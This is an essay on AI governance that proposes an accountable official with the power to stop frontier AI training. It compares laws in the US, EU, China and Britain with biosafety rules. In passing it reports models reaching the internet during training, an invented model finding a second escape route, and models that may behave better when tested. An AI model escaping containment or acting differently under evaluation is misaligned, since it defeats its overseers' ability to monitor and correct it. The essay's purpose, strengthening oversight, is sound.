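Congress may soon decide for every state whether AI developers must name an accountable person. In July 2026, Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules for the largest developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as public descriptions of models, plans for managing risk, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. The list doesn't include a named official, although Crowell & Moring say the bill also calls for strong corporate governance, which could allow for one.

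*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office says the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A state might then be unable to bring back SB 1047's signature requirement. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a vote in December, but he called the process "frustratingly slow".

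### The EU code divides the job among several people

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, says much more about who should be responsible for what. Its chapter on safety and security deals with "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. Companies that sign it agree to define who is responsible for these risks at every level of the organisation. The code describes an arrangement that it will presume to be good enough:

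- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks goes to the executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research, who pass narrower responsibilities down to their managers.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
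- **Assurance** goes to someone like a head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the whole system works.

This resembles the division between an airline's accountable executive and a data protection officer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, would fit the ownership role well, but he could not also be the executive who monitors it. Anthropic has signed the code, so it needs another executive to do the monitoring if it wants to benefit from the presumption.

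The code asks companies to give these people enough staff, money, computing power and information, but it does not require companies to publish their names. A company can use a different arrangement if it can show that it does the same job. Responsibility can also pass through several layers of managers, which may bring back the problem of many hands unless someone records where each person's responsibility ends.

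Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Breaking a commitment in the code is not an offence in itself, but the Commission can take these commitments into account when it sets the fine. The company pays the fine, and the Act doesn't add a personal fine for a chief risk officer who fails to do her job.

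The Act does require developers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it, which can be a person or a firm. The representative is mostly a contact who answers the regulator's questions, checks that the developer has prepared its technical documents, and keeps copies of them. But a representative who has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act must resign and tell the regulator why, which is more than the select agent rules require when a Responsible Official leaves.

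### China names a person, mainly for public services

Chinese companies whose algorithms could shape public opinion or mobilise people must file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. On the filing form, they must name a person responsible for algorithm security (算法安全责任人). The requirement to file began in 2022 with recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose which videos people see, and rules issued in 2023 extended it to generative AI services.

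The 2022 rules make the company mainly responsible for algorithm security, and their fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) also target the company. China's Cybersecurity Law requires anyone who runs a network to appoint a person in charge of its security, and it lets the government fine the managers and staff directly responsible for a violation. The maximum personal fine has been 1 million yuan since January 2026. The person fined need not be the one named on the form, so the law allows liability to depend on who had control rather than who held the title.

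The filing duty depends on who uses a service, not on how dangerous its model is. A company that trained a powerful hacking model and used it only internally wouldn't have to file it under these rules. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal model of this kind.

China regulates AI research through ethics committees. Under rules in force since December 2023, universities, institutes and companies that do AI research in ethically sensitive areas must set up an ethics review committee with at least seven members. Some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems used where they could endanger people's safety or health, also need a second review by outside experts. These rules cover more AI research than the American rules for universities do, but they make a committee responsible rather than a named person.

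### British proposals

Britain has no law that makes frontier developers name a responsible person. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in 2023 and again in 2025. It would have led to regulations requiring every business that develops, deploys or uses AI to designate an "AI officer" to ensure safe, ethical and unbiased use. Companies that publish a strategic report would have had to name the officer in it.

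The bill has not become law. Its requirement to publish the officer's name is a good idea that almost every other instrument lacks, but the rest of the proposal is too broad. A bakery that uses a chatbot to answer customers would need an AI officer, as would a frontier developer, and "unbiased" use has little to do with whether an agent escapes from a test.

Senior managers in finance are a partial exception, because they already answer for any AI used in their areas. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year who in a firm should be accountable for harm that AI causes. That explanation would help a bank's customers, but it would apply to the bank that uses a model, not the company that trained it.

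The Online Safety Act of 2023 offers a narrower model that could work for AI developers. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, demands information from an online service, it can make the company name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure it complies. The manager can go to prison for up to two years if the company ignores the demand or knowingly gives false information and she failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent this. She has a defence if she didn't know the company had named her.

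Some AI chatbots already fall under this Act, for instance because they search the web. The manager is responsible only for whether the regulator gets truthful information, which is a small part of safety. But one person can reasonably control that part, and the Medicare breach showed that a lot can depend on when a company tells outsiders what it knows.

### Penalise the company or reach the individual?

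The argument for regulating only the company is that it makes the money, sets the budget and can change how it works. Fining it also avoids making a scapegoat of a security chief. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, favours the FRONTIER Act because it would hold both developers and their licensed verifiers to one public standard. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier that did poor work. This approach relies on organisations checking one another rather than on personal liability.

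Others think even companies should not face liability. The CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, and a coalition of business groups still opposed SB 1047 after the perjury clause, which threatened executives, was removed. Their main objection was that the bill imposed "untenable liability risks on developers". They also argued that it would affect independent labs and academics as well as the largest companies. Wiener made SB 53 much milder, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes his summary of the change as "No liability." He meant liability for the harm that models cause, since the attorney general can still fine a company for failing to publish or report what the law requires.

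The case for penalizing individuals starts with how small these fines are. A company can easily pay $1 million, and its shareholders bear the cost, while the executive who approved a false report may still get her bonus. She would be more careful if her own freedom or money were at stake. Wiener's original perjury clause followed this reasoning. Nearly 50 Conservative MPs argued similarly in January 2023, when they pushed the British government to add criminal penalties for managers whose companies defied orders to protect children online.

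Evidence from other fields only modestly supports this view, and it is weakest for the kind of certification that SB 1047 required. Those who would hold only the company liable therefore have a reasonable case against prison sentences, but they have not made much of a case against naming an official. A legislature can require a senior officer to sign a statement and explain what she checked, while fining only the company, which is roughly the approach SB 1047 ended up taking. If the statement later proved false, the attorney general would know whom to interview first and which documents to request.

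## How should the role be written for an organisation developing advanced AI?

A company can appoint an accountable official without waiting for a law, and it can write a better role than existing laws require. The official should be able to stop work at once, form her own view before she hears the review committee's, and answer to the board instead of the managers whose work she can stop. A company can also have a committee, internal audit and outside auditors, but it can't give all of these jobs to one person. Biosafety is the obvious model, but it only partly fits AI development.

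### How far does the comparison with biosafety hold?

In *Catching bugs*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) considered the select agent programme a promising precedent for AI because an institution needs a registration even to do research, whereas most licensing applies to finished products. The government has also been willing to use its powers. It suspended or revoked 10 registrations between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 institutions were registered. Between 2014 and 2021, it refused 8 of the 20 proposed experiments that met its definition of restricted work.

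These figures don't show how many accidents the programme prevented, and much of the study's other evidence comes from interviews with three former CDC officials. Its main criticism, which matters more for AI, is that the programme works from a list, like the 2014 dual-use policy, and so can miss a newly engineered pathogen. Canada also keeps a list, but it requires a licence for risky work on engineered pathogens too, and laboratories must plan how to control the risks. Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that AI rules should combine checklists for known dangers with case-by-case judgement. They think development may need to slow or pause where nobody can judge the risk reliably.

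The virologist's project has a beginning and an end, so a committee can read the whole plan before she starts, but AI development continues from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one way to divide it into stages for research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. However, a model can become dangerous in the middle of a stage. In September, an OpenAI model still in training reached the internet through a network fault. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, which is sooner than a committee could have met.

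A laboratory also usually knows the dangers of what it is handling, such as Ebola virus, before work begins, whereas an AI developer has to train a model and then test it to find out what it can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on these risks and warns that some new safety practices may undermine established risk management. The FAA expects catastrophic failures less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) found no AI developer that had explicitly set a comparable limit. Without such a limit, an official can't know in advance which approvals a board will later consider reasonable.

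Tests are also harder to trust in AI research than in research on viruses. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, observes that "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world doesn't try to deceive the experimenter. But a model that can recognise a test might behave better during it. AI agents also carry out some of the research, so an official has to find out what the agents did overnight as well as what the staff had planned.

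NIH can withdraw a university's funding, but a frontier developer gets most of its money from investors and customers, who want the work to continue. The select agent rules apply to anyone who holds the agents, whoever pays for the research. A licence requirement for training the most capable models could cover AI developers in the same way, but the United States has no such requirement.

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* covers the use of AI in biology, but two of its proposals would also work well for the training of AI. The first is a register of incidents and near misses, which would have recorded the early signs that OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face breach. The second is that laboratories in which AI runs the experiments should set stop conditions, so that it is clear in advance when an experiment must halt for review. A rule that any unauthorised contact with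 the internet ends the test would have spared the on-call staff a difficult judgement.

Biosafety therefore offers AI companies a good model of an official with defined duties and an obligation to report, but a poor model for the timing of reviews, because a single approval at the start can't cover work whose dangers appear later.

### Four designs

The best argument for giving one official the authority to stop research is that she can act quickly and must explain herself afterwards. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI has a central system that can halt any research task within 35 seconds of a decision. An automated monitor can give the order, and if the central system fails, the models stop producing output until it recovers.

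Software may stop a run before any official can respond. Deciding whether to restart it is harder, as with OpenAI's hacking tests on 7 July. An official who alone has to justify a restart has good reason to ask questions first. The main weakness of this design is that nobody corrects her if she is wrong, tired or too eager to please.

A deciding committee can include a biologist, a security specialist and someone who understands the company's network. It is harder for a chief executive to put pressure on seven people than on one. But committees are slow, and they bring back the "problem of many hands", in which responsibility is spread across so many people that it is hard to hold any one of them accountable. Important decisions may also never reach the committee. OpenAI writes that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, wording that doesn't specify which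 ones must be.

Campos and colleagues propose **separate risk and audit functions**. In their framework, each risk has an owner who manages it, the board oversees senior managers' decisions, and an independent audit function can challenge them. Before the final training run, the company does most of the preparation, such as setting limits and working out which safeguards each result would require. This should reduce arguments later, when a delay costs more.

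*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how auditors could examine the models, the systems around them and the decisions people make about them. The best argument for internal audit is that auditors can discover controls that are written down but not followed. Equifax, a credit reporting company, had risk registers and written procedures in 2017, but it left known security flaws unpatched, and hackers exploited them.

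Internal audit is generally too slow to control a training run. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, and even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major new models appear about every 110 days. They favour an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. A purely internal team can look as if it is assessing its own work, while a fully external one would need access to the company's most sensitive information.

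**A board committee with outside auditors** has the most power over the chief executive, because directors can usually dismiss him. It also includes people whose careers don't depend on the company. The companies that signed the White House accord are now setting up this arrangement. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and that they aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027.

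This design is weak because part-time directors and visiting auditors depend on what the company shows them. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside the company for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

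One company can use all four designs if nobody has to check their own work. The official can't chair the review committee, because her approval would then no longer be separate from the committee's. The head of internal audit can't approve training runs, because internal audit has to judge those approvals. The table shows one way to combine the four designs.

| | Before a training run | During the run | Afterwards |
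| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accountable official | Approves or refuses | Can stop it at once; must approve a restart | Explains her decisions to the board |
| Review committee | Approves or refuses | Must approve a restart | Looks for dangers it missed |
| Internal audit | Tests whether the stop mechanism works | Takes no part in decisions | Checks how the official and the committee did their jobs |
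| Board safety committee | Sets limits on acceptable risk | Hears about any stop within a day | Questions the official |
| Outside auditors | Examine the company's tests | Sample the monitoring records | Publish their findings |

### What is a second approval worth?

An official who must approve work alongside a committee adds protection only if she catches dangers that the committee misses. For example, suppose the committee wrongly approves 20% of dangerous projects, and the official working alone would wrongly approve 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, she also misses 30% of the dangerous projects that the committee approved, so requiring both approvals lets through 6% of all dangerous projects.

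The extra protection also stops more safe projects. If the committee and the official each wrongly stop 10% of safe projects, a safe project has a 90% chance of getting past each of them and an 81% chance of getting past both, so together they stop 19% of safe projects.

If the official repeats the committee's judgement, the figures stay at 20% and 10%. The table applies these rates to a company that reviews 50 dangerous and 1,000 safe projects. It also includes a partly independent official, who misses 60% of the dangerous projects that the committee missed and wrongly stops 5% of the safe projects that it approved.

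| Who must approve | Dangerous projects that go ahead | Safe projects stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee alone | 10 of 50 (20%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Committee and an official who repeats its judgement | 10 of 50 (20%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Committee and a partly independent official | 6 of 50 (12%) | 145 of 1,000 (14.5%) |
| Committee and a fully independent official | 3 of 50 (6%) | 190 of 1,000 (19%) |

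The fully independent official prevents seven dangerous projects and stops 90 more safe ones, or about 13 needless stops for each dangerous project she catches. That is worthwhile if the dangerous projects could shut down hospitals and a needless stop means two weeks' delay, but not for routine changes to a chatbot. The ratio also worsens as dangerous projects become rarer. With only five among 1,000 safe projects, she would needlessly stop about 129 for each dangerous one she caught. A company should therefore require two approvals only for its riskiest work.

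A project must need both approvals to go ahead. If either were enough, the reviewers would stop a dangerous project only if both caught it, and 44% of such projects would proceed. The rule for research on people avoids this by letting officials block a study but not approve one that the committee has rejected.

On these numbers, independence matters more than skill. An independent official who misses half of all dangerous projects still cuts the share that goes ahead from 20% to 10%, but even a brilliant official has no effect if they always defer to the committee. A second check may also make the committee less careful, but with the original official, the committee would have to miss two-thirds of dangerous projects before the share that goes ahead returned to 20%.

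Nobody has measured these error rates for AI companies, but the official and the committee are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If both read the same flawed test report, they will probably miss the same danger. Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend several independent layers of protection for this reason, so that one unexpected failure doesn't defeat them all. An official therefore needs sources of information independent of the committee's, as well as her own vote.

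### A role description

Calder is an invented company with 900 employees that trains frontier models. Without the explanations, its description of the accountable official's role would fit on a page.

**Scope**

> The official reviews every training run above a size the board sets, every test with safeguards switched off, every new internal use of a frontier model, and every public release. This includes work by contractors. The official may also require any other project to be submitted for review.

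The clause covers more than releases because the main incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue more generally that AI's risks arise during development and not only when people adopt it. The size limit means the official doesn't have to review hundreds of small experiments, but she can still choose to review one that looks alarming.

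**Appointment and removal**

> The board's safety committee appoints the official for five years and sets her pay, which does not depend on sales, releases or the share price. Only this committee can remove her, and it must give written reasons to her and the outside auditors. She must not have worked in model development during the year before she starts.

A chief executive who can dismiss the official can get round a refusal by replacing her. The board still needs the power to remove her, for example if she approves runs without reading the evidence or stops them without being able to explain why. Losing the post is a real penalty, and evidence from other fields doesn't strongly support adding a personal fine.

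The clause requiring a year away from development follows a suggestion by Gomez and colleagues that auditors shouldn't check controls they recently helped design. It will rule out some good candidates in a small field. It also gives little protection if Calder's founders control the board.

**Reporting line**

The official reports to the board's safety committee and meets it every month without managers present. She attends the chief executive's planning meetings but takes no instructions from him about her reviews.

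Internal auditors report to the board for the same reason. The official should still attend planning meetings, because changing a training run is much cheaper before the company has reserved the computers for it.

**Budget**

> The board gives the official at least eight technical staff and 1% of Calder's computing power for her own tests. Managers may not reduce either during the year.

If she relied on the developers' test results, she would tend to make the same mistakes as the committee. She needs computing power as well as money, or she will have to queue behind the researchers whose work she is checking. Safety work can use a lot of computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Calder's 1% is a guess, which the board should revisit after a year.

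**Access to information**

> The official and her staff may read any log, test result or incident report about the work she reviews without asking its owner. Anyone who sees a model get round a restriction must tell her office within an hour, even if the incident looks harmless.

The right to look is of little use to someone who doesn't know there is anything to find. OpenAI's leaders were in that position with the agents' message board. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance. A duty to report makes such overlooking harder. It will also produce many false alarms. The official's staff will attract anyone trying to steal Calder's secrets, so they should work only on its most secure computers.

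**Stop authority**

> The official may immediately stop any work within her scope. Nobody may restart it until both she and the review committee approve. After seven days, the board's safety committee may overrule her in writing, and is then accountable for the restart.

Seven days gives the official time to investigate, and the board's power to overrule her limits the damage if she is too cautious. This arrangement is weaker than the one-way rule for research on people, but a board that couldn't overrule its official might dismiss her instead. Overruling her openly at least leaves a record of who took the risk.

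**Deputies**

> Two deputies, also appointed by the board's safety committee, have the same powers when on duty. The official or a deputy is always on call. If the post of official is empty for more than 60 days, Calder starts no new work that needs the official's approval.

Training continues at night and over holidays, so Calder needs someone who can act at any hour. If managers chose the deputies, they could pick an agreeable one and hold difficult requests until that deputy was on duty. The 60-day limit gives the board a reason to fill the post, and it matches the number of days each year that a stand-in can cover for a hospital's radiation safety officer.

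**Written reasons**

> Before she sees the committee's vote, the official records her decision, the evidence she relied on and what would change her mind. She does this for approvals as well as refusals.

Writing first protects the independence that makes her approval worth having, because it is easy to agree with seven colleagues who have already voted. Kierans and colleagues also recommend that companies document how they weigh risks against benefits, and why. Two pages should be enough for most decisions. Some officials will write defensively because they expect lawyers to read their notes, and Calder can't entirely prevent that.

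**Disclosure**

> Calder publishes the official's name. Every three months, it also publishes a list of her stops and refusals and any decisions to overrule her. If a Calder model enters another organisation's systems, she tells that organisation within 48 hours of learning about it. Calder may redact secrets but not criticism.

OpenAI met this deadline with its breach in New South Wales, so the deadline is realistic. The official doesn't need a manager's permission, because managers may prefer to wait for a better moment. The rule on redactions resembles Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, under which OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

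**Protection from retaliation**

> Calder may not dismiss, demote or otherwise penalise the official, her staff or anyone who reports to her for raising an honest concern. It pays her legal costs unless a court finds that she lied or hid evidence.

An official who depends on her salary may soften her warnings, as some biosafety staff do. The promise to pay legal costs could matter a great deal to anyone who remembers the case against Tim Brown at SolarWinds. Under the exception, Calder wouldn't have to pay the legal costs of an official who concealed a breach.

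### One training run

Calder plans to spend 30 days training a model on software tasks, including hacking exercises, using computers that cost $500,000 a day. The official's staff spend a week trying to reach the internet from inside the training system and fail. She records her approval, on condition that any outside contact stops the run automatically. The committee then votes five to two in favour.

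An engineer changes a network setting on the sixth day. At 2.40 a.m. on the tenth, the model reaches an outside server. The monitor halts the run. The deputy on call confirms the stop and wakes the official. By noon, the engineers have corrected the setting, and the head of research wants to restart the run.

The official writes down her refusal that afternoon. The engineers have closed one gap, but she wants to know why nobody repeated the tests after the setting changed. The committee has seen the repair and votes that evening to restart, but under Calder's rules the run stays off.

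Her staff then ask everyone on the project whether they have seen anything similar. A contractor remembers an odd alert from the eighth day, which he hadn't reported because he took it for a fault in the monitor. It turns out that the model had found a second route, which the repair didn't close. The engineers close it, her staff repeat their tests, and both she and the committee approve a restart six days after the stop, a delay that has cost $3 million.

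Six days is not excessive by recent industry standards. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after its own model reached the internet in September. But if the contractor had remembered nothing, Calder would have spent most of the $3 million on reassurance, and the head of research could fairly have complained. The official would then have had to convince the board that her questions were worth asking, given what she knew on the first afternoon.

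If the model escaped again a week later, the contractor would have to explain the missing report to an investigator, the engineers would have to explain the faulty repair, and the official and the committee would have to explain their decision to restart. The official's notes would show which tests she had relied on. None of this would help if the monitor had missed the contact, so she should spend much of her computing budget on testing the monitor.

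### A university laboratory

A simpler arrangement than Calder's would be enough for the computer scientist who wants to build an agent that finds and exploits software flaws. Her university could appoint a part-time official, perhaps shared with two or three nearby universities, and a technical deputy. The official would review projects based on what their AI systems can do, such as attack computers or control laboratory equipment, rather than which department they belong to. The official's authority to stop work would cover the university's computing cluster and its accounts with AI companies.

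A university can't expect the official to read every experiment that an AI agent proposes. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that the committees that review human and animal research may have to handle many more proposals once AI systems generate them. If an agent proposes 300 experiments a week, the official should instead approve limits on what it may do and the conditions under which it must stop. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reviewing AI-enabled biological research before it begins and throughout its life cycle. A computer scientist should likewise return for a new review whenever she replaces the model inside her agent with a more capable one.

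Professors with private money might still avoid the official. GovAI proposes requiring biosafety certifications or assurances from anyone who wants access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities. A similar condition for models with hacking abilities would stop laboratories without an official from using them, whoever paid for the research. But the companies that sell access would do much of the checking, and they have a reason not to turn customers away.
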